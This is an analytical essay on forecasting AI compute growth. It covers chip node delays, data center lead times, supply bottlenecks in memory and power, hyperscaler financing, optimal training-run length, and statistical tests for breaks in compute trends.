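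The first target for 10 nm was late 2016, two years after 14 nm actually started, so it already included all of the earlier delay. At one point people had expected the first 10 nm chip as early as 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips*. The 10 nm node was then delayed further, and the lag behind the old rhythm grew from one year at 14 nm to about four years at 10 nm.

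In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the company's cadence was "closer to 2.5 years than two". If each node doubles the density of transistors, that change lowers density growth from 41% a year to 32%. The two nodes together took eight years, rather than the five that this cadence implies. The causes of the delays also persisted. According to DV Hardware's *Intel admits 10nm is delayed, confirms 14nm Kaby Lake*, Krzanich said in 2015 that lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern, kept getting more difficult. McGrath (2018) reported in *Intel Delays 10nm Volume Production Until 2019* that the share of working chips was improving more slowly than Intel had expected.

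Intel's best answer was that each new node now raised density by more than before. In slides for investors and analysts, Mistry (2017) gave the 10 nm node 2.7 times the transistor density of 14 nm, well above the usual doubling. Density had risen from 3.3 million transistors per square millimeter at 45 nm to 15.3 million at 22 nm, or about 47% a year between 2007 and 2011. At 10 nm it was 100.8 million. If that node had arrived in 2017, as Intel still planned when it showed the slides, density would have grown 37% a year since 2011, close to a doubling every two years. Volume production started in 2019, so growth was only 27% a year. The larger increases made up for about one of the four lost years. They may also have caused some of the delay, since a more ambitious node is harder to get working.

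Nvidia's recent chips do not show such a chain of delays, because the gap between Blackwell and Rubin was shorter than the gap between Hopper and Blackwell. When one company is repeatedly late, its customers can often buy from rivals. Growth in total compute slows only if the rivals and their suppliers both lack enough factory capacity to make up the shortfall.

### Lead times that lengthen with scale

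Growth can also slow when no project is late against its own plan, because larger projects need longer plans. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time for each scale of investment by a single AI lab:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
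| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

A straight line through the midpoints rises by a little over one year per tenfold increase in investment, and Epoch AI rounded this to one year.

A longer lead time does not slow growth by itself, because a company that knew how much compute it would want in 2030 could order it earlier. Epoch AI's argument assumes that investors are unsure of the returns. They pay for one increase in compute, then wait until the new models are in use before deciding on the next. Longer construction slows growth by lengthening the wait between these decisions.

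To find the new growth rate, let a be the old growth in orders of magnitude per year and L the years of extra lead time per order of magnitude. The old trend reaches X orders of magnitude above today's compute after X/a years. The longer lead time adds L × X years. Dividing X by the total time gives the new slope:

a / (1 + aL)

For fourfold annual growth, a is 0.60 orders of magnitude a year. If L is one year, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year to lead times, the slope falls to 0.38, or 2.4-fold growth a year, and the lag grows by 4.5 months a year. Epoch AI also said that lead times might lengthen by only four months per tenfold increase, which would leave 3.2-fold growth. It compared those four months with eight, although it used a full year elsewhere in the post. Eight months would give 2.7-fold growth.

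Whether L is applied to compute or to spending matters as much as its value. The lead times in the table depend on spending. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so fourfold annual growth in compute takes only about 2.7-fold growth in spending. A one-year L applied to spending lowers spending growth to twofold a year. Compute then grows 3.0-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold if L is applied to compute directly.

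### Epoch AI's chart

Epoch AI illustrated the argument with OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was growing that stock 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, it would have one around 2035, according to the chart.

Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.82 orders of magnitude. One extra year per order of magnitude would therefore delay the $1 trillion cluster by about 1.8 years, to around 2032, rather than by five years. Epoch AI wrote that the delays "accumulate" but did not give a formula.

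One rule that does reproduce the chart adds the extra lead time to every year's growth. When compute is X orders of magnitude above its start, each year's worth of the old growth takes 1 + LX years. The total delay is then:

L × X² / (2a)

With L = 1, X = 1.82 and a = 0.34, this comes to 4.9 years. If investors instead moved in tenfold steps, as the post suggests they might, and waited an extra lead time before each one, the delay would be about 2.6 years.

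Under the plain rule, OpenAI's growth drops from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year and stays there. Under the rule that matches the chart, growth keeps falling, to about 1.3-fold by the time the cluster costs a trillion dollars. In the standard case of fourfold growth, the same rule would reduce growth to twofold after the first tenfold increase and 1.6-fold after the second. Growth would keep falling like this only if companies finished each year's expansion before beginning the next. They don't, so the plain rule is better for forecasting.

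### Build times in 2026

Measured build times give some support to longer lead times, though less than the table implies. The two Colossus sites are the cleanest comparison because xAI built both. It finished the first, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Colossus 2 took about 15.5 months to reach a gigawatt, with roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. An elevenfold increase in computing power came with 11 or 12 more months of construction, close to Epoch AI's figure of one additional year per tenfold increase.

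But 122 days was exceptionally fast. A data center of that size typically takes one to two years to build, Epoch AI estimates, and a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years. The gigawatt site has roughly ten times the computing power and takes about seven months longer than the middle of the one-to-two-year range. If L were seven months, fourfold annual growth would fall to 2.8-fold.

Individual sites vary too much for either comparison to be conclusive. Epoch AI found times to a gigawatt ranging from 1 to 3.6 years when it introduced its data center hub in November 2025. It also counts from when workers visibly clear land or begin construction, which leaves out the months of permits and negotiations that are also part of the lead time. That earlier stage may have become longer while construction got faster.

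The post's forecast was too pessimistic for at least one large site. It gave Meta's Hyperion a lead time of four to five years, putting it above 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to open in January 2028, about three years after work began. These dates may refer to different stages, since Quartz (2026) still gave 2030 as the completion date for a 2 GW first phase.

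The strongest reply to the lead-time argument is that companies started more projects at once as projects got bigger. OpenAI's computing capacity still quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI also planned to roughly triple its compute spending from 2025 to 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI had expected longer lead times to reduce.

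Building in parallel works less well for chip factories. A lab can rent ten buildings from ten developers, but most of the chips inside come from the same few factories. The relevant spending is therefore the whole industry's, which has already passed $300 billion, the level at which new factories are needed according to the table. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, although these figures also cover buildings and non-AI equipment. If lead times slow the trend, they are more likely to do so through chip supply than through data center construction.

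### Inputs that grow more slowly than demand

A data center needs chips, memory, networking and power together. If none can replace another, the scarcest one decides how much compute can run. Suppose planned compute grows by the factor g a year, while the supply of one input is enough for r times today's compute and supports growth by a lower factor, h. The input begins to limit compute after:

ln r / (ln g − ln h) years

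If there is enough memory for twice today's compute, and memory supply can support 2.5-fold annual growth in compute when fourfold is planned, a shortage begins after about a year and a half. From then on, compute grows 2.5-fold a year. A larger initial stock of memory would postpone the shortage but would not change the growth rate that follows. Over a long enough period, compute can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing necessary input allows, even if that input is plentiful today.

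The factor h has to include improvements in how well builders use the input. The power capacity of the largest data center has grown about 2.3-fold a year and its computing capacity 3.3-fold, so computing capacity per watt rose by a little over 40% a year. If power capacity at the largest site grew only 1.5-fold a year, its computing capacity could still grow 2.1-fold a year.

A shortage usually first appears as a lengthening queue. If total orders grow by a factor of g each year and total deliveries by a factor of h, the wait for a new order lengthens by (ln g / ln h) − 1 years every year. If orders triple and deliveries double each year, the wait grows by seven months a year. A buyer at the end of the queue sees each project delayed longer than the last, although the supplier may be delivering more than ever.

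Grid connections appear to fit this pattern. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's newsletter, puts the wait for grid power at two to three years in 2024 and four to seven years in many core AI markets in 2026. Taken literally, the midpoints imply that the wait grows by 18 months each year. The longer waits are weak evidence that real demand is growing, because developers often request connections they will never use, as the volume of requests in Texas suggests.

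Meanwhile, developers keep opening gigawatt sites about two years after construction starts. Some obtained their grid connections earlier, and others build their own power plants. Several of Meta's Prometheus tents, for example, were waiting for such plants. A grid connection is therefore not strictly necessary, but turbines and other power equipment can also run short, and Ambition Capital reports that their lead times have been increasing too.

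A buyer can pay to shorten its own wait. The same newsletter cites a regulatory filing showing that the data center developer QTS paid $55.1 million to speed up a project by four months. Unless the payment adds equipment or workers, it only moves QTS ahead of another buyer and leaves total compute unchanged.

Memory is harder to replace. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that only three suppliers remain worldwide and that tight supply has given them unprecedented pricing power. AI companies can still outbid makers of phones and laptops, so memory for AI can grow faster than total memory output, but only until AI uses all of it. If AI used a quarter of the output and its demand doubled every year while output grew by 20% a year, AI would need all of the output in about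 2.7 years.

Spare capacity at chip factories has also allowed temporarily faster growth. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum essay, estimated that AI used only 5% to 10% of the capacity of TSMC's most advanced nodes. For the following three years, the commenter expected chips to improve 1.35-fold a year, AI chip production to grow 1.65-fold and the share of those chips used in one training run to grow 1.5-fold, so that training compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year. Once AI has taken up the spare capacity and the share stops rising, the commenter expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold, so that training compute would grow less than 1.6-fold a year.

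The weakest-link rule can badly underestimate compute growth if applied carelessly. A Stanford course page lists annual growth of 45% for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy capacity, then takes the lowest figure as the growth of effective compute supply. Yet the world's installed stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. AI compute can grow faster than overall energy capacity while AI can take a larger share of that energy and get more computing from each watt.

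It is also hard to predict which input will run short. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated four separate limits on the size of training runs in 2030, set by power, chips, data and the time signals take to travel between chips. Its estimate for chips ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, and its highest estimate for data allowed over 3,000 times as much training compute as its lowest. The best argument against expecting any particular shortage to last is that high prices give suppliers a reason to build. If new factories catch up after two or three years, the shortage causes a lag that may later shrink. Growth stays lower only if supply keeps expanding more slowly than demand after suppliers have had time to respond.

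### When late capacity delays the next investment

A data center can depend on an earlier one for money even if the two have separate sites, workers and suppliers. Suppose a developer pays for each expansion with revenue from the previous one, and one round of building, selling and reinvesting takes two years. If the capacity in every round opens six months late, the revenue and the next order also come six months late. The repeated-slip formula applies again, and fourfold growth falls to threefold.

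Intel cut its 2015 capital budget by another billion dollars, partly because staying longer on 14 nm let it put off buying equipment for 10 nm.

AI companies can lose sales when they lack computing capacity. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) described how Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Epoch AI put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $47 billion by May. If sales had been proportional to compute, a tenth less capacity for three months would have cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion in revenue.

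How much such a loss slows the next investment depends on who is paying. Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for their data centers with cash from their own operations. Epoch AI found that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow had grown about 23%. It projected that capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

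The projection was right. According to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026), the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion from operations. A year earlier, their cash from operations had exceeded their capital spending by $143.5 billion. They also cut share buybacks by 83%, so they had already used one of the easier ways to free up cash.

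Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow turned negative sooner than their own trends implied. Epoch AI had extrapolated that this would happen in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Alphabet spent more than it took in during the second and third quarters of 2026, and Meta did so in the third. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion in free cash flow in the third quarter, but it expected capital spending to rise from $39 billion to more than $50 billion in the next quarter, and it sold $25 billion of bonds.

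New capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year only because spending grows 70% a year, and that spending growth now depends heavily on outside money. If spending could grow only as fast as operating cash flow, new capacity would grow 1.8-fold a year and fall about four months further behind its current trend each year. With flat spending, it would grow 1.5-fold a year. *Slowdown After 2028* applied the same reasoning to the largest training systems and found that growth would fall from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year once budgets stopped rising.

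Lower chip prices could soften such a slowdown. One commenter on the essay estimated that Nvidia's profit margins might make up as much as 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing a margin that large would let the same budget buy 2.5 times as much compute. But this could happen only once, so it would raise the level of compute without permanently raising its growth rate.

Financial analysts expect spending to level off. Their consensus forecast, as charted by Vanguard, rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If chips kept improving at the same rate, growth in new capacity would drop to about 2.1-fold in 2027 and 1.5-fold a year after that. But the consensus has a poor record. The Next Web (2026) reported that the forecast for 2026 had risen from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion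 in July.

### Borrowing against future revenue

Late revenue doesn't have to delay the next order if lenders will pay for a data center before the previous one has earned anything. Anthropic provides the best evidence that they will. It announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

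About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection, so it pays investors 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

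Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use. Google backs the rent. Fluidstack starts paying rent only when the developer delivers a building, so a delay first hurts the developer, which borrowed to build it. At the Lake Mariner site, the debt is $3.2 billion at 7.75%, and three months without rent would cost about $62 million in interest, or 2% of the loan. A well-funded developer can absorb one such delay. If many buildings were late, lenders would probably ask for higher rates or more of the developer's own money, and some later projects would start smaller or not at all.

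Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading labs. An article in The Information about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda named capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck, but those companies can't raise capital as easily as Google or Broadcom. Both claims can be true, since lenders may favor projects with a strong guarantor.

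The guarantees are also less independent than they look. Google backs Fluidstack's rent, and its parent, Alphabet, now spends more than its operations bring in. Alphabet easily raised about $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt in the third quarter, but a fall in confidence would affect Alphabet, the labs and the smaller cloud companies together. Meta's shares fell 7% in October after it reported strong sales and higher spending. At the end of that month, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connected a wider fall in technology shares to the five companies' spending plans, now as much as $828 billion for the year.

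So far, investors have complained about the spending but kept funding it. The financing feedback has not visibly slowed compute growth, but it could now take effect much faster than it could have in 2023, when the large companies could fund a bad year themselves.

### When training runs reach their useful length

Growth in training compute can slow even if there is enough money and every chip arrives on time, because part of that growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier language model training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

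Runs stop getting longer because an early start locks in old technology. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model on a fixed date. Starting T years earlier gives it T years of computing, but with the hardware and algorithms of the starting date. If these improve together at a continuous rate q, the value of the run is proportional to:

T × e^(−qT)

This is largest when T = 1/q. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so q = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best run length is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Frontier runs should reach this limit around 2027.

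Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the best length for a training run. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be less than six months. Developers would then have to shorten their runs, which would temporarily reduce growth in training compute below 3.6-fold a year, although the better algorithms would more than offset the effect on capability.

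Estimates of compute growth without longer training runs differ because they start from different trends. The breakdown of the largest models since 2018 gave 2.4-fold growth, while a participant in a discussion published by Epoch AI estimated between 2.5-fold and 3-fold. The participant thought developers could increase compute faster, because many train on only part of a cluster. Going from half a cluster to a whole one would double a run's compute, as much as two years of lengthening runs would have added. After that, developers would need to build clusters faster or connect several.

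### When leading labs run out of compute to take over

A lab can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it. If its compute grows by g a year and the world's by h, a lab with share σ would need all the compute in the world after:

ln(1/σ) / (ln g − ln h) years

In practice its growth has to slow earlier. In May 2026 Epoch AI considered a case where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would double their share in about two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year, as the more recent estimate suggests, they would reach 80% in a little over three years. That would be early 2029 if they started from 20% at the end of 2025.

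Other labs are competing for the same chips. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is between 38% and 51% of the compute then in operation, depending on how long chips take to install. If all five quadrupled their compute each year, their share would reach 80% in one to two years. They probably won't all grow that fast, and OpenAI's spending on compute is now only tripling each year.

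Forecasts that extrapolate a leading lab's compute growth can easily miss this limit. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow 40-fold by December 2027. Growth in the world's stock of compute would provide about tenfold, and the remaining fourfold would have to come mostly from an increase in the company's share of that stock, which can't continue indefinitely. On a logarithmic scale, that fourfold increase is nearly 40% of the projected growth.

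A lab can also move compute from serving customers to training. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, so this could at most roughly double its research compute, and the company would lose the revenue that pays for expansion. Research received a larger share in 2024.

The alternative is for the labs' demand to increase world production. For the labs' compute to keep growing fourfold a year after their share of the world total stops rising, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year at the current rate of improvement in chips. Starting from the $1 trillion or so expected for 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Unless AI speeds up the whole economy by then, a lab that has been quadrupling its compute every year will slow to roughly the world's 2.6-fold growth, even if all its chips and buildings arrive on time. If its training runs have also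 stopped getting longer, its training compute will grow about 2.3-fold a year instead of fivefold.

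## Testing a compute series for a step or a change of slope

People often dispute the cause of a delay while it is happening, so forecasters also look for its shape in the compute data. One regression can test for a one-time delay and for slower growth together. If the trouble began at time b, the regression is:

ln C(t) = α + β × t + δ × S(t) + γ × (t − b) × S(t) + noise

S(t) is 0 before b and 1 afterward, so the last two terms are zero before the break. β is the slope before the break, ln g. The step coefficient, δ, is the sudden change in log compute, and −δ/β is the lag in years. The slope coefficient, γ, is the change in annual log growth, so the new annual growth factor is e^(β+γ).

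If compute grows fourfold a year, the slope β is 1.39. A one-time delay of six months gives a step δ of −0.69 and no change of slope (γ = 0), while a fall to threefold growth gives δ = 0 and γ = −0.29. If compute drops below its old trend and then catches up, δ is negative and γ is positive until compute returns to that trend, where the regression needs a second break.

A regression that leaves out either the step or the change of slope can mistake a one-time delay for slower growth, or the reverse. Suppose compute slips by six months, then keeps growing fourfold a year. With two years of data after the slip, a regression with a change of slope but no step would estimate growth of only about 2.4-fold a year. The opposite error is smaller. If growth instead falls to threefold a year, a regression with only a step would, after two years, put compute about 25% below trend, equivalent to a delay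 of two and a half months.

When Epoch AI compared the training compute of Chinese and other models, it excluded downward jumps because it considered them implausible at the frontier. It tried regressions with one break or none, with and without an upward jump, and chose among them with a score that favors a close fit and penalizes extra terms. A late chip generation could cause a downward jump, which this method could show only as slower growth or noise. The result also depended on the minimum number of models in each segment. When Epoch AI lowered that minimum from ten to five, the preferred fit for non-Chinese models gained a break in late 2019, and the later growth rate fell from 4.8-fold to 4.4-fold a year.

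### Perron's two kinds of break

Economists have argued about the same distinction for decades. In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) allowed each US economic series one break. For a set of long historical series, the break was a drop in level at the 1929 crash, which is equivalent to a one-time delay. For quarterly national output after the Second World War, it was a lower growth rate after the 1973 oil shock.

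Perron wanted to know whether the economy recovers from ordinary setbacks. When his model included the two breaks, most series returned to their trend after other disturbances. If the breaks are left out, the standard tests can't reject the hypothesis that every shock is permanent, however long the series. So if an analyst leaves even one slowdown out of the model, every shock to a compute series can look permanent.

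Perron took both dates, 1929 and 1973, from history. In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews objected that economists had picked these dates because they already knew what had happened to the economy. When Zivot and Andrews estimated the break dates from the data instead, they found weaker evidence against permanent shocks for many of the same series. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* also deals with unknown break dates.

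Searching for the date of a break makes false alarms more likely, because an analyst ends up testing the quarter where chance has produced the largest apparent break. If the analyst searches the middle 70% of a series for a shift in average growth, the estimated shift has to be about three standard errors from zero, instead of two, to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. The two-standard-error threshold is valid only if the date comes from outside the series, for example from a supplier's announcement of a late chip.

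A break can also be gradual. *Unit Root Tests with a Breakpoint*, a guide to the statistics program EViews, describes one version of each test for immediate breaks and another for breaks that take effect over several periods. A canceled building causes an immediate break, while tighter lending would probably slow construction over a year or more.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Both of the usual noise models give a straight line on a logarithmic chart when there is no noise. In the first, compute fluctuates around a fixed trend:

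ln C(t) = α + β × t + e(t)

A bad quarter does not affect the next one, and compute soon returns to the line. In the second, a random walk with drift, each period starts from wherever the last one ended:

ln C(t) = ln C(t−1) + β + n(t)

In this case, a bad quarter lowers every later value of compute by the same percentage, because compute has no tendency to return to its earlier trend line. The effects of such shocks add up over time.

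Choosing a noise model requires an assumption about whether developers make up ordinary delays. They always do if the noise is variation around a fixed trend. In a random walk, ordinary delays are small one-time delays, which differ from large ones only in size. Slower growth is a separate event in both models because it changes the growth rate, β.

### How long shocks lasted in 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, tested the random walk on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. They started with 66 and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper. They made each forecast using only data up to a past year, calculating the average annual change in cost over the previous five years and extending it from that year's cost. They compared over 6,000 of these forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, with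 the actual costs.

The errors grew with time roughly as a random walk predicts, but they were too large for a model with independent shocks. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's shock carry over into the next:

change in log cost = β + v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

A θ of 0.63 matched the size of the errors. Under this model, a technology that is 10% more expensive than expected one year will, on average, be about 17% above its expected path the next year and stay there.

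The value of θ is less certain than the lack of recovery. Many of the costs are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year produces a θ of about 0.27 even if the underlying shocks are independent. A direct estimate from the individual series gave 0.25, but Farmer and Lafond found that this value did not fit the forecast errors, so they chose 0.63 to match them. The higher value may therefore also reflect real changes in growth rates, which the model leaves out.

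In practice, a forecast should extend the trend from the latest observation rather than from the old line. If compute is six months behind, the central forecast keeps it six months behind. This is a good default, but Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which have no backlog of orders. A backlog can help compute catch up, because buyers who wait for a late chip can still take delivery of it, as they did with Blackwell. Most of the series also had only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few to establish which noise model is right for any single technology.

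### How long it takes to detect slower growth

Suppose a forecaster knows the old growth rate and the date of a possible break, and wants to detect a fall from fourfold to threefold growth a year. The change in log growth is ln 3 − ln 4 = −0.288 per year. An estimate of that size is at least two standard errors from zero only if its standard error is 0.144 or less.

Around a fixed trend, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each quarterly value. If the regression estimates both a step and a new slope from n quarters after the break, the standard error of the annual slope is:

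σ × √(192 / (n × (n² − 1)))

This falls to 0.144 when n × (n² − 1) reaches about 9,280 × σ². With σ = 0.2, it must reach 371. Seven quarters give 336 and eight give 504, so detection takes eight quarters, or two years. With σ = 0.4, it must reach 1,485, which takes 12 quarters, or three years.

In a random walk, let K be the standard deviation of the shocks that build up over one year. After T years they have a standard deviation of K × √T. Dividing by T to get average annual growth leaves a standard error of K/√T, so detection takes:

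T = (2K / 0.288)² years

Detection takes 1.9 years with K = 0.2 and 7.7 years with K = 0.4. K has to be the standard deviation of yearly noise. If each quarter's shock had a standard deviation of 0.2, K would be 0.4.

| Noise model | Noise of 0.2 | Noise of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend, no step possible | 1.25 years | 1.75 years |
| Fixed trend, step also estimated | 2 years | 3 years |
| Random walk, yearly noise | 1.9 years | 7.7 years |
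| Random walk, yearly noise, θ = 0.63 | 3.1 years | 14 years |
| Random walk, quarterly noise | 7.7 years | 31 years |

In a plain random walk, doubling the noise quadruples the time needed to detect a change of slope. Around a fixed trend, it adds only about 60%, because the gap between the old and new trends keeps widening while the noise stays the same size. More frequent data can also help around a fixed trend, but they hardly help in a random walk, since only the length of the record matters there.

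Both noise levels are realistic for computer hardware. In Farmer and Lafond's data, yearly noise was 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for memory chips. Total compute may be smoother because it combines many suppliers.

Detection usually takes longer than the table shows, because at the times listed the estimate has only about an even chance of exceeding two standard errors. Under the random walk, reaching an 80% chance takes about twice as long, or 3.8 years with noise of 0.2. A forecaster who has to search for the break date needs three standard errors, which multiplies the random-walk times by 2.25 and the fixed-trend times by about 1.3.

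The old growth rate is also uncertain. If the forecaster has only three years of earlier data and the series is a random walk with noise of 0.2, the test takes 5.4 years to reach two standard errors instead of 1.9. With noise of 0.4 and less than 7.7 years of earlier data, the test never reaches two standard errors, because the uncertainty about the old rate alone is too large.

Larger steps are easier to detect. When compute grows fourfold a year, a six-month delay lowers log compute by 0.69, which is 3.5 times the quarterly noise even in a random walk with K = 0.4. A one-month delay lowers it by only 0.12. In a random walk with K = 0.2, a typical quarterly shock is 0.1, so no amount of later data can show whether the one-month delay was unusual.

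### New capacity since 2023

AI chip sales provide a large change of slope to test. Epoch AI estimates that growth in new capacity fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table shows totals from Epoch AI's January 2026 sales estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents. The data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon start only in 2024.

| Quarter | Nvidia and Google | Change from previous quarter | All five companies |
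|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.12 | | |
| Q2 2023 | 0.24 | +110% | |
| Q3 2023 | 0.39 | +61% | |
| Q4 2023 | 0.53 | +36% | |
| Q1 2024 | 0.69 | +30% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0.82 | +19% | 1.12 |
| Q3 2024 | 1.02 | +23% | 1.36 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.52 | +50% | 1.90 |
| Q1 2025 | 2.14 | +41% | 2.72 |
| Q2 2025 | 2.52 | +18% | 3.05 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.17 | +26% | 3.89 |

Growth slowed throughout 2023, so January 2024 is more a convenient dividing line than a real break date. By the last quarter of 2023, growth was down to 36% a quarter, or 3.4-fold a year. Part of the slowdown was inevitable, because the H100 had only just gone on sale and its first percentage increases were from a very small base.

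For the five companies together, quarterly growth since the start of 2024 averaged 27%, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 in logs. If the series is a random walk, this means yearly noise of 0.18, close to the lower case in the detection table. The fall in yearly growth from sixfold to 2.5-fold is 0.88 in logs, three times as large as a fall from fourfold to threefold. With one year of data before the break and two and a half after it, the standard error is about 0.21, so the fall is about four standard errors. That is enough to pass the stricter test for an unknown break date.

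Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of 3.3-fold growth in total capacity came from a single line fitted to quarterly sales since 2022. Its 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 excludes the 2.5-fold rate of the latest two years. The interval measures how precisely the data determine the average slope, assuming the slope never changed, so it didn't show that growth had already slowed.

The data also contain an artificial step, because three companies were added in the first quarter of 2024. Recorded new capacity rose by 73% from the previous quarter, but new capacity from Nvidia and Google grew by only 30%. The rest of the increase came from the three added companies, which supplied 25% of the new total. In a regression with a break in January 2024, their addition looks like a gain of almost four months on a trend of 2.5-fold growth per year. Epoch AI expects their absence from the earlier data to have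 little effect on its estimated growth rate, since they made up less than 10% of cumulative sales when they were added. That is reasonable for a trend over four years, but not for a test of a step at exactly that date.

### Has growth in new capacity slowed again?

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported signs of further slowing that were not statistically significant, but a non-significant result was likely even if growth had slowed. Suppose an analyst splits ten quarters of data in half and compares the average growth rates. With yearly noise of 0.18, the standard error of the difference is about 0.23. For the difference to reach two standard errors, growth would have to fall from about 3.2-fold a year in the first half to twofold in the second. A fall from 2.5-fold to twofold would take 2.6 years of data to detect, even if the old rate were known exactly.

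The cycle of chip generations makes the test harder, because quarters within a cycle are not independent. Growth was fastest when Blackwell arrived, so a lull just before Rubin would not be surprising. Comparing the same point in each cycle would avoid some of this problem. The third quarter of 2024, the last before Blackwell sales began, had 1.36 million H100-equivalents. If the trend is 2.5-fold growth per year, the second quarter of 2026, the last before Rubin, should have had about 6.8 million. A much lower figure would be better evidence of a slowdown than a few weak quarters in a row.

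One supplier can also noticeably change total new capacity in a single quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the doubling of Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 added about 1 million H100-equivalents. If total new capacity was about 7 million in the second quarter, that increase alone raised it by 14%, more than half of a normal quarter's growth.

### Revisions to the sales data

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that most companies do not disclose how many AI chips they sell, so nearly all of these figures are estimates. An error that stays the same in every quarter, such as a price that is always 10% too high, shifts the whole line without changing its slope, but an error that affects only newer chips changes the slope. For example, Epoch AI's model undercounts Blackwell chips. Raising its figures to match Nvidia's disclosed total would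 increase estimated growth between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025 from 2.6-fold to 2.8-fold a year.

The latest quarter is the least reliable. In the January 2026 data, the last quarter of 2025 is incomplete because it includes only about a month of sales by Nvidia and Google and none by AMD. Someone who overlooked the table's warning would see new capacity fall by 60%.

Filling in missing data can hide a slowdown. To estimate the total power capacity of AI chips, Epoch AI extended the sales of Nvidia, Google and AMD to the end of 2025 at their average growth rate since early 2024. This is a sensible way to estimate a total, but the filled-in values can't reveal a slowdown because they were calculated as if growth had continued at the same rate. A test for a break should use only quarters with reported sales, and the forecaster should repeat it after each revision.

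### The largest data center

The trend for the largest single site has far fewer data points. Epoch AI describes its 3.3-fold growth rate as a fit to ten past records, although its published table lists only nine. A regression on those nine also gives 3.3-fold, with a 90% interval of about 2.9 to 3.7. Epoch AI's simulations, which also vary the dates and capacities of the sites, gave a much wider range, 2.3 to 5.1. The regression interval reflects only how far the points are from the line, so it leaves out errors in the opening dates or in which sites count as records.

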